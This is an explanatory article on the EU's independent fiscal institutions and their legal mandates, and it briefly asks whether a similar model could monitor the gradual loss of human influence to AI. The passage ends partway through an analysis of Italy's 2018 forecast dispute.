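# National fiscal councils required by the EU, the European Fiscal Board, and whether the model could serve for monitoring AI

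## Why the euro area wanted independent budget watchdogs

A fiscal council is a publicly funded, non-partisan national body that assesses a government's fiscal plans and forecasts, which cover taxes, public spending and borrowing, but does not set policy. EU legislation calls these bodies "independent fiscal institutions", or IFIs. Between 2011 and 2013, European law began requiring the states that share the euro to have one. The EU's 27 member states now have 32 IFIs, because five states split the work between two institutions. In its report *on the capacity and tasks of independent fiscal institutions in the EU* (2025), the European Commission (the EU's executive) lists the legislation among the main causes of their spread. A separate five-member panel, the European Fiscal Board, advises the Commission and the Council of the EU (where national ministers meet) on supervising national budgets.

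National fiscal councils and the European Fiscal Board cannot change a tax or cancel a road project. They publish assessments, most of which governments may ignore. The case for writing them into law rests on the problem they are supposed to address.

### Deficit bias

Governments often have good reasons to borrow. A recession cuts tax revenue and raises spending on unemployment benefit, and a government that refused to borrow would make the slump worse. Deficit bias is the tendency to borrow more than such reasons justify, and more than governments or their voters later wish they had.

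Suppose a state collects and spends €100 billion in an average year. In a boom it collects €104 billion and spends it all. In a slump it collects €96 billion, still spends €100 billion, and borrows the difference. One boom and one slump together add €4 billion of debt, which the state could have avoided by saving the extra revenue from the boom. Although no single year's budget looks reckless, five such cycles add €20 billion of debt, before interest.

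Something like this seems to have happened across the rich world. Government debt in the OECD countries rose from around 40% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of a year's output) in the mid-1970s to about 75% in the mid-1990s, according to Calmfors and Wren-Lewis (2011), in *What should fiscal councils do?* They see no run of bad luck over those decades large enough to justify the rise. Why it happened is less settled. They sort the explanations into six groups, and the sorting matters because a watchdog that only publishes reports would help with some of them and hardly at all with others:

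- Voters lack information. They cannot easily check whether a spending promise fits the budget, and a government can hide the cost or move it off the books. Better information is a direct remedy here.
- People are impatient. Calmfors and Wren-Lewis compare the voter to a diner who has resolved to lose weight and then sees the dessert trolley. A partner at the table can help. A government could play the partner, but it might lose the next election for it, and a council has no election to lose.
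- The living take from the unborn. If today's voters knowingly leave the bill to their grandchildren, telling them so changes little, and the logical remedy would be to take the decision away from elected politicians.
- Parties compete. A government that expects to lose office can run up debt and so tie the hands of successors whose priorities it dislikes.
- Many hands reach into one purse (economists speak of a "common pool"). Each ministry or lobby gets the full benefit of its own project and bears only a sliver of the cost. A council's report can strengthen the finance minister against the rest of the cabinet.
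- Governments go back on their plans. A low-deficit promise that looks best today may stop looking best once people have acted on it.

The common-pool account has the best empirical support of these, since several studies have found larger deficits under more fragmented coalitions. But it can't be the full explanation, because Britain in the 2000s showed signs of deficit bias despite having single-party government, strict fiscal rules and an unusually powerful finance minister in Gordon Brown. The last explanation on the list looks weakest, because Wren-Lewis (2011), in *Comparing the delegation of monetary and fiscal policy*, concluded that such reversals are real but do not account for the bias.

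### Hopeful forecasts

Every budget depends on a forecast of next year's economy, and an optimistic forecast makes the deficit look smaller than it will be. Suppose a country has a GDP of €1,000 billion and its government collects 40% of GDP in tax. The finance ministry forecasts growth of 3%, which gives a GDP of €1,030 billion and revenue of €412 billion. It plans to spend €437 billion, leaving a deficit of €25 billion, or 2.4% of GDP. If growth is only 1%, revenue is €404 billion. Spending stays at the level parliament approved, so the deficit is €33 billion, or 3.3% of GDP. The two-point error in the growth forecast has added almost a full point to the deficit, which now exceeds the EU's legal limit of 3% even though the planned deficit was below it.

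An honest forecaster would make errors like this in both directions, but the incentives favour optimism. Calmfors and Wren-Lewis write that politicians may overrate their own power to raise growth and may press civil servants for optimistic numbers. If that is the source of the bias, a state can fix it fairly easily by moving the forecast, or a veto over it, outside the ministry without moving any of the decisions.

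### Why it became everybody's problem

When a state with its own currency borrows too much, it bears most of the cost itself, because its interest rates rise and its currency falls. In a monetary union, the cost spreads to other members. They share a central bank and an exchange rate, so a state in trouble cannot devalue, and banks in one country hold the government bonds of others. Once lenders doubt one government, they look harder at similar ones and charge them more too. The other members then have to choose between lending to the weak state and letting it default on its creditors, including their own banks. Under the EU treaties each state still controls its own budget, but the European Court of Auditors' *EU requirements for national budgetary frameworks* (2019) gives these spill-overs, and the threat to monetary stability, as the reason states must coordinate their budgets.

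The first attempt at coordination was the Stability and Growth Pact of 1997, the EU rules that limit government deficits and debt and set out how states are supervised. A deficit may not exceed 3% of GDP. Debt may not exceed 60% of GDP or, if it does, must be falling towards that level at a satisfactory pace. A state that breaks the limits can end up in an "excessive deficit procedure", in which the Council tells it how to correct the breach. Since 2024, yearly supervision has focused on the net expenditure path, a year-by-year ceiling on growth in government spending that each state has agreed as part of a plan lasting four or five years. Under the European Parliament and Council's 2024 regulation *on the effective coordination of economic policies and on multilateral budgetary surveillance*, the Commission first proposes a trajectory to states above either limit, which have four years to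 adjust and can request up to three more. The ceiling covers roughly the part of the budget that a finance minister controls. It leaves out interest payments, spending that EU funds cover, national co-financing of EU programmes, one-off items, and the part of unemployment benefit that rises and falls with the economy. It also nets out new tax measures, so a government that raises taxes may spend more.

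A country can comply with its path while still breaching the older limits. On 24 November 2026, the Commission gave its opinion on 17 draft budgets for 2027 (EUbusiness, *States urged to act on EU policy priorities and control public finances*, 2026). It judged eight compliant, two at risk of non-compliance, and six at risk of "material" non-compliance, while Bulgaria was awaiting a revised path. The eight compliant budgets included those of France and Italy, which are among the ten states still in excessive deficit procedures.

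### Greece, and what the rules had missed

By the time of the debt crisis, the pact had a poor record. Calmfors and Wren-Lewis counted 177 cases before 2008 in which a member state could have broken the deficit or debt rule in a given year. States did so in 44 of them, nearly a quarter, even on a generous reading that treated any fall in the debt ratio as satisfying the debt rule.

In April 2009 Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, published a Greek deficit of 5.0% of GDP for 2008. In October the Greek authorities submitted two new sets of figures within three weeks. The second put the 2008 deficit at 7.7%, and the planned deficit for 2009 rose from 3.7% to 12.5%. Eurostat declined to validate the data. The European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) found that officials had submitted incorrect data and reported some figures by telephone without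 a written record. The national statistical institute was not independent of the finance ministry, so political pressure and the timing of elections could influence its figures.

Eurostat had already exposed Greek misreporting on eleven issues in 2004. Between 2004 and 2009 it visited Athens ten times and attached reservations to the Greek data five times. It could do little more, because the regulation in force gave it no power to audit. The system relied on governments reporting in good faith and had no provision for deliberate misreporting.

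The two revisions reflected different failures. The jump from 5.0% to 7.7% concerned a year that was already over, and preventing that kind of error takes an honest statistical office. A fiscal council relies on the same official statistics as everyone else, so it would probably have been misled too. The jump from 3.7% to 12.5% concerned a plan. The recession and accounting decisions explain part of it, but the Commission also listed budget slippages in an election year. It noted that neither Eurostat nor any other Commission service scrutinised the planned figures that states reported. A national watchdog could provide that scrutiny.

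Ireland and Spain showed another weakness in the pact, since neither had broken its limits in any year before 2008. Both governments had treated revenue from a boom as permanent income, and their budgets collapsed when the boom ended. A government in that position can comply with a rule that covers only the current year's deficit, but an outside forecaster might at least ask how long the boom can last.

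Greece lost the confidence of lenders in 2010 and needed rescue loans from the other euro states and the International Monetary Fund, and Ireland followed later that year. In its loan agreement of December 2010, Ireland committed to set up an advisory fiscal council. A task force under Herman Van Rompuy, then president of the European Council, had recommended independent fiscal bodies that same year. *The next decade of the EU's economic governance framework* (Lane 2026) starts its history of the EU's present arrangements with that recommendation. EU finance ministers had already agreed in 2005 that domestic arrangements should complement the Stability and Growth Pact, but this became an obligation only because of the crisis.

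### What a fiscal council is, and what it is not

Many early proposals for fiscal councils took independent central banks as their model. But central banks can set interest rates, whereas no fiscal council can impose a deficit target on its government. The usual explanation is that taxes and spending are too political to hand over to an independent body. Wren-Lewis suggests another reason, that economists do not agree on how much debt a state should have.

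A small model from his paper with Calmfors shows how deep the disagreement goes. A government has inherited some debt and must service it with taxes, and the harm that taxes do grows with their square, so that one year of very high taxes hurts more than two years of moderate ones. Write T for the tax level, r for the real interest rate, and β for the weight that the government gives to next year relative to this one. The least harmful plan satisfies

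T(this year) = β(1 + r) × T(next year).

If β(1 + r) equals exactly 1, taxes should stay constant and debt should stay at its current level, whatever that is. If β(1 + r) is even slightly above 1, taxes should fall gradually towards zero and the government should very slowly pay off all its debt. A tiny change in one assumption therefore moves the right long-run debt target from the current level to zero. Calmfors and Wren-Lewis take this as a reason to leave the decisions with elected governments and delegate only the evaluation.

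An audit office differs from a fiscal council mainly in timing. Auditors examine what a government has already spent and whether it got value for the money, while councils examine plans and forecasts before the money is spent. The OECD's *Creating champions of fiscal sustainability* treats these roles as complementary. Finance ministry forecasters also look ahead, often with the same data and models as a council, but they work for the minister whose budget depends on their forecasts.

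According to the OECD, fiscal councils restrain governments through persuasion. *Fiscal Councils*, a paper from the research network CEPR, contains a model in which a council reduces deficit bias without any control over policy, because voters learn to tell good fiscal policy from bad and even a well-meaning government then has more reason to choose the good. In a separate paper, Calmfors argues that breaking its own rule damages a government's reputation more when somebody credible points it out. Both arguments assume that voters listen and care. Auditors and economists generally associate well-designed councils with less biased forecasts, but this doesn't show which caused which.

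A few countries had independent budget watchdogs long before the EU required them. The Netherlands had its Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB), Denmark its Economic Councils, Austria the Institute of Economic Research (WIFO), and Belgium both the Federal Planning Bureau and a section of its High Council of Finance that dealt with public borrowing. Most had a broader job than watching the budget, and several were forecasting institutes first. Coalition politics may explain part of their usefulness, because parties that distrust each other's figures can base an agreement on figures from an outside body. The Commission notes that the Danish and Dutch governments respond to the institution's assessments by tradition, even where no law requires it. After 2010, the euro area tried to create something similar through legislation in countries without that tradition.

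### Three kinds of legal act

The EU and its members used three instruments for this, which bind states in different ways. An EU regulation applies directly in every state it covers, without action by the national parliament. An EU directive sets requirements that each state must write into its own law by a deadline (transposition). Each state decides how to do this, so the resulting laws tend to differ between countries. A treaty between governments is outside EU law and binds only the states that ratify it.

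In the Fiscal Compact, part of a 2012 treaty, states promised to put a balanced-budget rule and independent monitoring into national law. The European Court of Auditors pointed out that the EU's Court of Justice could rule only on whether a state had written the promise into its law. No EU institution could make the state apply that law afterwards.

Some researchers worry about gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. Could a mandate like the one for fiscal councils create national bodies to track this loss, and oblige governments to respond to their findings?

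## How the law of 2011 to 2013 made the councils compulsory

Three legal acts dating from between November 2011 and May 2013 made fiscal councils compulsory, where previously only a few countries had them. The acts overlap, partly because the EU was in a hurry. The Commission drafted the first in three months, and national parliaments then had to deal with all three at about the same time.

### Directive 2011/85

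In November 2011 the EU's finance ministers adopted Directive 2011/85, one of six laws known as the "six-pack". It applied to every member state, inside or outside the euro, although Britain was exempt from parts of it. Each state had to have its own numerical fiscal rules, such as a ceiling on the deficit or on spending. Checks on whether the government followed these rules had to rest on "reliable and independent analysis" by independent bodies, or by bodies with "functional autonomy" from the budget authorities. Functional autonomy is the looser standard, because it allows a unit to belong to a larger public institution and share its building and payroll, as long as nobody there tells it what to conclude.

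The directive did not list the features that make a body independent, set rules on appointments or funding, or require governments to answer the analysis. It required forecasts to be realistic but let finance ministries go on producing them. The Commission called the directive's contents "minimum requirements" and argued that best practice would not have suited the differences between national administrations.

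States had until 31 December 2013 to write the directive into national law. If one missed the deadline, the Commission could open an infringement procedure, which starts with letters to the government and can end before the EU's Court of Justice. According to the European Court of Auditors, governments eventually adopted 323 national measures but notified the Commission of only 67 on time. In January 2014 the Commission opened cases against 17 states. It closed 14 of them within the year and Bulgaria's in 2015, but took Slovenia to the Court of Justice in July 2017. Slovenia finished its legislation in 2018 and Czechia in 2019.

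So a state that did nothing did eventually face a consequence, but these cases only concerned whether a government had sent in its laws. The Commission took even longer to check what the laws said. It began with informal exchanges, scheduled partly by when governments were available to hold them in English. The first 18 lasted more than 65 weeks on average, against a target of 20. Seven euro states, including Germany, France and Italy, waited until July 2019, although together they had 77% of both the euro area's output and its public debt in 2014.

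### The Fiscal Compact and the common principles

In March 2012, 25 governments signed the treaty that contains the Fiscal Compact. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission presented under Article 8 of the Treaty* (2017), the Compact binds 22 of them: the 19 states that then used the euro, plus Bulgaria, Denmark and Romania. Article 3 required each of the 22 to write a balanced-budget rule into national law by 1 January 2014, preferably in the constitution.

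The rule applies to the structural balance, which is the budget balance excluding the effects of the economic cycle and one-off measures. Each state has its own target, the medium-term objective, which may not allow a structural deficit above 0.5% of GDP. The limit is 1% for states with low long-term risks and debt well below 60% of GDP.

Suppose a country with a GDP of €1,000 billion runs a deficit of €20 billion. A recession accounts for €12 billion of it and a one-off bank rescue for another €4 billion. The structural deficit is the remaining €4 billion, or 0.4% of GDP, and the country complies with the rule. If another economist attributes only €9 billion to the recession, the structural deficit becomes €7 billion, or 0.7% of GDP, and the country has broken the rule. Economists cannot observe the recession's share directly, so they infer it by comparing actual output with an estimate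 of the output that the economy could sustain at stable inflation. A finance minister who can choose the estimate can therefore sometimes determine whether the country complies, which is probably the best technical argument for an outside monitor.

If a state strays significantly from its target, or from the agreed route towards it, a national correction mechanism must start automatically. It obliges the government to correct the deviation over a defined period.

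The treaty devotes only part of a sentence to the national monitors, leaving their "role and independence" to common principles that the Commission published on 20 June 2012 and the finance ministers endorsed the next day. Under the last of the seven principles, the monitor must publicly assess whether circumstances call for the correction mechanism, whether a correction is going to plan, and whether exceptional events, such as a severe downturn, justify a temporary departure from the rule. The government must then comply or explain, meaning it either follows the assessment or says publicly why it does not. Under the same principle, the monitor should have a legal basis, freedom from instructions, the ability to speak publicly in good time, members appointed on merit, and enough money and information to do its job.

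The principles are not binding on their own, because the Commission set them out in a communication, which is not law. The European Court of Auditors noted that their only legal effect is as the basis for the mechanisms that the treaty requires states to build.

The monitor's influence also depends on what triggers the correction. In 15 of the 22 states, the correction starts when EU institutions find a significant deviation. Only Belgium, Bulgaria (which uses both triggers) and France made it start automatically when the national monitor finds one. Austria, Denmark, Germany, Latvia and Spain instead required each new budget to meet the target, whatever had happened the year before. The auditors concluded that where states copied the EU's criteria, the national mechanism was unlikely to take effect earlier than the EU's own procedure. A council in those states may well find the problem first,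 but its finding doesn't start the correction.

### Regulation 473/2013

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 473/2013* (2013) is one of the two laws in the "two-pack", and it covers only states that use the euro. It moved much of the monitoring regime into directly applicable EU law. It also gave the legal definition that the directive had lacked. Under Article 2, an independent body is either structurally independent or has functional autonomy from the budget authorities, and national law must guarantee it:

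- a statutory basis in laws, regulations or binding administrative provisions;
- freedom from instructions, whether from the budget authorities or from any other public or private body;
- the capacity to communicate publicly in good time;
- nomination of its members for their experience and competence;
- adequate resources and appropriate access to information.

Article 4 requires governments to base their draft budgets, due by 15 October each year, and their medium-term plans on macroeconomic forecasts that an independent body has produced or endorsed. Endorsement is the body's formal statement that the government's forecast is an acceptable basis for the budget. Article 5 requires independent bodies to monitor compliance with the national fiscal rules and, "where appropriate", to publish assessments on the same three matters as in the common principles.

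A macroeconomic forecast covers growth, inflation and employment, while a budgetary forecast covers what the state will collect and spend. The Commission had wanted independent bodies to produce or endorse both, but the final text required this only for the macroeconomic forecast. For the budgetary forecast, a government need only indicate whether an independent body produced or endorsed it.

That leaves a sizeable gap. The government in the earlier example expects a GDP of €1,030 billion, taxes 40% of it and plans a deficit of 2.4% of GDP. Even if a council has endorsed the growth forecast, the ministry can lower the planned deficit to 1.4% by assuming that better tax collection will raise the tax share to 41%. The growth forecast is unchanged and may be unbiased. All the optimism is in the assumed tax share, which nobody outside the ministry has to endorse.

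The regulation also lacks a duty to comply or explain. For euro states, this duty therefore rested on the common principles and on how each parliament had implemented them. It is odd to leave the duty there, since a body with no power over budgets depends heavily on getting an answer from the government.

States had to comply with Article 5 by 31 October 2013, five months after the regulation took effect. The regulation sets no penalty for a state without a working monitor, so the Commission would have to enforce the requirement through the ordinary infringement procedure. The European Parliament and Council exempted states under a loan programme from much of the regulation, including the yearly review in Brussels of their draft budgets, but not from the articles on forecasts and monitors.

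### A monitor, though not always a new one

These laws required each country to have a body with certain properties. The body did not have to be new, although people often describe the laws as having forced each country to create a fiscal council. The regulation's preamble expressly allows states to use a unit of an existing institution, provided that the unit has its own statutory regime, specific monitoring tasks and functional autonomy. It also lets a state divide the work between several bodies, though it says this is "not the preferred option" and that responsibility should be clearly divided.

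Many governments used this option. Of the 22 monitors that the European Commission listed in 2017, ten belonged to a host institution or had organisational ties to one. Finland and Lithuania used departments of their national audit offices, and Belgium used the existing section of its High Council of Finance. Denmark's long-standing Economic Council also took on the role, as a separate body. The Netherlands already had the CPB, which continued to produce the forecasts, but gave the monitoring of fiscal rules to the Advisory Division of the Council of State, an old constitutional body that advises on legislation.

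### Loans and lawsuits

For some governments, loan conditions were a more pressing reason to act than the deadline in EU law. Ireland promised its lenders a fiscal council nearly a year before the directive existed. Portugal's loan programme of May 2011 also called for one, and its parliament's law on the council's statutes dates from 19 October 2011, again before the directive. Spain had created a budget office in its parliament in 2010, but the office suffered from political pressure and poor cooperation from the government. When Spain asked for help with its banks in 2012, the terms included an independent fiscal institution, and a law of November 2013 established the Independent Authority for Fiscal Responsibility, or AIReF. The conditions of Greece's 2015 loans also included a fiscal council.

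The European Stability Mechanism, the fund through which euro states lend to members in difficulty, added a more general incentive. From March 2013 it could make new loans only to states that had ratified the treaty containing the Fiscal Compact. Once the year allowed for national legislation had passed, borrowers also had to comply with Article 3. Finland or the Netherlands could regard this as a remote concern, but a government that might soon lose access to the bond market would give up its most likely source of rescue if it refused to ratify.

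Loan conditions make it hard to tell how much of what followed was due to EU legislation. When the auditors examined the Commission's scores for the quality of national budget planning, they found that Cyprus, Greece, Ireland, Latvia, Portugal and Spain had all improved, but all six had been through financial assistance programmes. The Commission's analysis did not separate the effect of the directive from that of the lenders' demands. Legislation does, however, stay in force after a programme ends and the lender's influence fades.

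Under Article 8 of the treaty, the Commission would report on whether each state had written the required provisions into national law. If, after hearing a state's side, the Commission concluded that it had not done so, one or more of the other governments would have to take that state to the Court of Justice. A government could also sue on its own initiative. The Court's judgment would bind the parties, and if the losing state still did not act, another state could ask the Court to fine it up to 0.1% of its GDP, which is €1 billion for an economy of €1,000 billion.

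On paper, this is a stronger sanction than anything specific to monitors in the directive or the regulation. But only other governments could sue, and several of them had weak legislation themselves. They were obliged to sue only if the Commission first found that a government had failed to comply.

### The review of February 2017

The Commission sent out questionnaires after the deadline of January 2014, asked for clarifications in July 2015, opened a formal consultation in May 2016 and reported in February 2017, more than three years after the deadline. It reviewed the legislation, which was all the treaty required, and did not assess how well the arrangements worked.

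Six states passed without conditions: Bulgaria, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland and Malta. Eleven passed because they made formal commitments about how they would interpret or apply their laws, often with clarifications as well. Belgium, Greece and Luxembourg passed on condition that they make changes to the law that they had already announced.

That left Spain and Slovenia, which would be compliant "if and when" each corrected a particular fault. Spain's law gave AIReF broad access to information, but later implementing rules had narrowed it. A ministerial order of 2015 had placed the budget ministry between AIReF and the rest of the administration, and AIReF sued the government over the order before the two sides settled. Slovenia had passed a law establishing a fiscal council in July 2015 but, more than three years after the deadlines, had still not appointed any members.

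States also adopted the comply-or-explain principle unevenly. Fifteen had it explicitly in their national provisions. Belgium, France, Portugal and Slovakia had it for only some of the monitor's assessments. Austria, Denmark and Luxembourg had no such provision, and the Commission accepted their promise to behave as if they had. In Italy, one of the fifteen, the government had to explain itself only over significant differences of opinion, and only if a third of the members of the parliamentary finance committee asked, although it promised the Commission that it would do so without being asked.

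The European Commission's reasoning looks weakest for states that had put their budget rule in an ordinary law, because a parliament can usually override one ordinary law with another, including a budget. For Cyprus, Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Romania, the Commission decided that a public commitment to respect the rule, together with a strong monitoring body, made up for this. But Danish law did not oblige the government to respond to its monitoring body, and French law did so only in part, so the leverage of these two bodies also depended on a promise.

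The European Central Bank objected at the time that commitments are "not an adequate substitute for legal provisions" because nobody can enforce them. That seems legally right. But by generously finding every state compliant, or compliant in the near future, the Commission avoided a finding of failure, which would have obliged governments to take one another to court.

### What the auditors found in 2019

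The European Court of Auditors agreed that the legislation had encouraged national budget reform, and the number of councils had risen sharply after 2011. It was much less satisfied with the requirements themselves. Unlike the standards of the OECD and the International Monetary Fund, EU law did not cover the number or length of board members' terms, a council's control over its own staff, how its budget is set, or outside review of its work. The auditors blamed these omissions for how much the councils differ in form and strength.

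The councils had noticed the same thing, and in 2016 their association, the Network of EU Independent Fiscal Institutions, asked for minimum standards and a system for protecting them. In December 2017 the Commission proposed a directive to bring the substance of the Fiscal Compact into EU law, including the duty to comply or explain. The proposal didn't contain the standards the network wanted, and the European Central Bank warned that it might weaken the Compact's rules. It had stalled in the Council by the time of the audit, and the comply-or-explain duty entered EU law only with the 2024 revision.

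Nobody had seriously checked whether the arrangements worked. The Commission had reviewed the regulation in November 2014, too soon after it took effect to learn much. It had not yet begun to check systematically how states applied the directive. Its database on national budget frameworks relied mainly on governments' own reports, and scores could rise as soon as a parliament passed a reform. Italy's score rose after a new accounting law in 2009, although the country was still carrying out that law a decade later.

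The auditors also found a problem with the overlap between the councils and the Commission. Councils monitor national rules and the Commission monitors EU rules, but under the Fiscal Compact the national rules closely resemble the EU ones, and some councils assess the EU rules as well. The law did not require the Commission to rely on the councils' work or specify what should happen if the two disagreed. In a survey of 31 councils, a fifth had already reached a different conclusion from the Commission's. In November 2016, for example, the Irish council found that the government's plan for 2017 broke both domestic and EU requirements, while the Commission judged the same plan broadly compliant.

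The auditors treated such disagreements as a threat to the effectiveness of the rules, but the disagreements may also have had some value. The auditors had found that the Commission used its discretion extensively when it judged governments, and a council that always agreed with the Commission would have added little.

### Unelected experts and the power of the purse

Decisions about taxes and spending are close to the core of what parliaments are for, so an outside requirement to involve appointed economists in them was bound to raise questions of legitimacy. Fasone (2022), in *Constitutional role of independent fiscal institutions in the eurozone*, treats the requirement as close to unprecedented. EU law had often made states adapt their institutions, but it had not before obliged them to have special bodies for budgetary work alongside governments and parliaments. Some lawyers have suggested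 that this could conflict with the EU's duty to respect the constitutional identity of its members.

The worry is greater because parliaments are the ones that lose influence. Governments negotiate their budget plans with Brussels, and parliaments often learn the result late. If a council then puts its authority behind rules that voters already see as foreign, elected members have even less room to choose.

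Merlo and Fasone reply in *Differentiated Fiscal Surveillance and the Democratic Promise of Independent Fiscal Institutions* (2021), starting from the political philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that people are free when nobody holds power over them that they cannot control. On this view, euro-area citizens were already subject to two kinds of uncontrolled power before any council existed. Other countries' governments hold the first kind. If a neighbour borrows recklessly, citizens who never voted for its government bear some of the consequences, and leaving the euro is too costly to be a realistic way out. A citizen's own government holds the second kind, because it knows far more about the budget than parliament or the public and can use that advantage to borrow for the next election. Deficit bias is then a failure of democratic control as well as an economic problem, and a body that publishes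 what the government knows could reduce it.

Merlo and Fasone distinguish three models of fiscal council. A "trustee" takes decisions itself, as a central bank does, and so replaces one uncontrolled power with another. An "agent" works under the government's influence and risks becoming a branch of the treasury. An "orchestrator" makes no decisions but gives parliament, the press and the public the means to challenge the government. Merlo and Fasone class all the EU's councils as orchestrators, though some are close to one of the other models. The Dutch CPB writes the forecasts on which the government builds its budget and estimates the cost of the parties' election programmes, which brings it close to a trustee. Ireland's finance minister appoints the members of the Irish council, which in Merlo and Fasone's view puts it closer to an agent than its French or Italian counterparts.

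This is why they argue for national variety. Parliaments, courts and oppositions work differently in each country, so a council useful to all of them will differ too. Italy, for instance, set up a new office in parliament instead of using its Court of Auditors, whose members are mostly lawyers who review spending after the event. France, by contrast, built its High Council of Public Finances on that kind of court.

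France also offers some of the better evidence that councils can help a parliament. Between 2013 and about 2022, finance committees called in the High Council's president more than 30 times. The Constitutional Council ruled in 2012 that the High Council's opinions count when judging whether a multi-year budget law is "sincere", meaning based on honest figures. Opposition members have since cited those opinions when challenging budget laws before the Constitutional Council. None of the challenges has succeeded, but the opposition had an independent document to argue from. In Ireland, criticism from the council in 2016 led to a debate in parliament and revised projections for the 2017 budget.

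An earlier study by Fasone of parliamentary questions, hearings and comply-or-explain procedures in Ireland, Italy and Spain found, by contrast, that all three parliaments had made too little use of their councils. Fasone had expected closer ties between council and parliament to bring tougher scrutiny, but found no significant difference between Italy's office, which is inside parliament, and the other two councils. In 2018 the Italian office refused to endorse the government's forecasts, which is about the strongest signal it can send, but the opposition did not invoke the procedure that would have made ministers explain themselves. The government revised its budget only after the Commission had also rejected it.

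The reply seems to answer the narrow charge that experts have taken over the budget, since no council in the euro area can change a budget. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about where the councils came from. A parliament that needs a rescue loan is not really free to vote against one of the loan's conditions, and the government of the day often chose what form the council took. When Spain's government set up AIReF in 2013 with a link to its own budget ministry, the Socialists, the United Left and several regional parties objected. They wanted a single council inside parliament.

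## What a fiscal council does in a budget year

A euro-area budget occupies the national fiscal council for more than two years. For the 2027 budget, the government published early forecasts in April 2026, had to present a draft by 15 October, and needs parliament to adopt it by 31 December. Full-year figures will arrive in spring 2028, and the council may still be arguing about them that summer. Budgets therefore overlap, and every spring a council checks last year's accounts while the finance ministry prepares forecasts for the next year.

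The European Parliament and Council set the autumn dates in the 2013 regulation. EU law requires some of the checks along the way and leaves others to national law or to the council's own initiative:

| Time of year | What the council checks | Must a euro-area council do it? |
|---|---|---|
| April and autumn | Forecast of growth, inflation and employment | Yes, an independent body has to produce or endorse it |
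| Autumn | Forecast of revenue and spending | No |
| Autumn, and the spring after the budget year | Compliance with national fiscal rules | Yes, but the regulation does not fix the timing |
| Spring after the budget year | Need for a correction, and its progress | Yes, "where appropriate" |
| Spring after the budget year | Compliance with the EU's net expenditure path | No, unless the government asks |

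### Producing, endorsing and assessing a forecast

A council that produces forecasts supplies the growth and inflation figures on which the government builds its budget. A council that endorses forecasts accepts or rejects the one the finance ministry has written. A council that only assesses forecasts publishes an opinion on the ministry's, which the government can use even if the opinion is negative.

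In late 2025 the European Commission counted five councils that produce the forecast and 14 that endorse it, some of them through an attached committee. The five producers are the old forecasting institutes in the countries that have two councils: Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Slovenia. In two euro states, Finland and France, the council only assessed the forecast. Finland has since given the job of endorsing it to its Economic Policy Council, which did so in spring 2026, according to the Network of EU Independent Fiscal Institutions' *European Fiscal Monitor* (2026). Most councils outside the euro had little or no part in the forecast.

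Producing the forecast gives a council the most control over the figures, but a forecaster is a poor judge of its own record. Austria deals with this by having WIFO write the forecast and a separate body, the Fiscal Advisory Council, evaluate it afterwards. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the latest evaluation covered 2005 to 2023 and found no systematic bias in either WIFO's or the finance ministry's forecasts.

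### From the draft forecast to the letter

Endorsement is the most common arrangement, and Italy's version is unusually well documented. The Parliamentary Budget Office (PBO) and the finance ministry signed an agreement in September 2014 on what information the ministry hands over and which variables the PBO judges. Each autumn the ministry drafts a baseline forecast, which assumes that government policy doesn't change. The PBO then makes its own forecast and asks three private institutes, CER, Prometeia and REF.ricerche, for theirs. All four use the ministry's assumptions about matters outside Italy's control, such as world trade and oil prices, so differences in those assumptions can't explain a disagreement with the ministry.

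The PBO uses the four forecasts to set a range of acceptable values for each variable. It also checks whether the ministry's figures fit together, sends its comments, and waits for the ministry's final version. In 2018, the PBO commented on a draft on 13 September and the ministry issued its baseline on 17 September, according to the Parliamentary Budget Office's *Endorsement of trend macroeconomic scenario presented in the Update*. The PBO endorsed the baseline two days later.

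Then the ministry adds the effects of the new budget to the baseline. The four forecasters rerun their models, changing only what the budget affects, and the PBO decides whether to endorse the ministry's new forecast. EU law requires only this second decision, since the draft budget is based on the forecast that includes the new measures. Italy added the separate decision on the baseline, which lets the PBO catch excessive optimism before the argument about the budget begins.

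A council can endorse a forecast that differs from its own best guess. A ministry could choose a figure near the top of the range every year and have it endorsed every time. In earlier years, the PBO had endorsed forecasts with slightly high real growth because growth including inflation, which matters more for tax revenue, was still within the range.

### Illustration: half a point of growth

Suppose a government assumes growth of 1.5% and its council expects 1.0%. Assume also that the budget's sensitivity to the economy is about 0.5, so that each 1% of lost output adds half a percentage point of GDP to the deficit. The deficit will then be worse by

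0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25% of GDP.

In an economy of €1,000 billion that is €2.5 billion. A planned deficit of 2.8% of GDP becomes 3.05%, just above the EU limit.

No forecaster can confidently predict growth to within half a point, so one such gap proves little. But if the government makes the same error four years running and never adjusts its spending, output ends up about 2% below plan and the deficit about 1% of GDP above plan.

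### The Italian refusal of October 2018

Italy's new government wanted a minimum income for poor households, earlier retirement and lower taxes for small businesses. It also wanted to cancel a rise in VAT, the sales tax, that was already in law. The official plan in April 2018 was for a 2019 deficit of 0.8% of GDP, and the autumn plan raised this to 2.4%. The ministry forecast 2019 growth of 0.9% without the new measures, and the PBO had endorsed that forecast. With the measures included, the ministry forecast 1.5%.

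On 13 October Pisauro (2018), who chaired the PBO, wrote to the finance minister, Giovanni Tria, that the board would not endorse this forecast. The PBO accepted that the budget would raise growth but thought the ministry had exaggerated the effect. The ministry's forecast of 1.5% growth was 0.2 percentage points above the highest of the four independent forecasts. For investment in capital goods, mostly by private firms, the gap was more than two points.

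The PBO also objected to the ministry's inflation forecast. Cancelling a VAT rise makes goods cheaper than they would otherwise have been, and the ministry had cut its forecast of consumer price inflation by 0.8 points. But it had cut its forecast of inflation across the whole economy by only 0.2 points, and the PBO could find no good reason for so small a change. The ministry's forecasts of real growth and economy-wide inflation added up to 3.1%, compared with 2.7% in the highest independent forecast and 2.4% in the middle of the range. In the independent forecasts, lower inflation offset the extra real growth from the budget, so the middle estimate of their total did not change.

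Pisauro also showed what 1.5% would require quarter by quarter. The PBO expected growth of 0.1% in each of the last two quarters of 2018. Output would then end the year at a level that gave 2019 a head start of 0.2%, even if the economy stood still from January. Growth in the first quarter of a year raises output in all four quarters, growth in the second raises it in three, and so on, which gives roughly

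annual growth = head start + 2.5 × quarterly growth.

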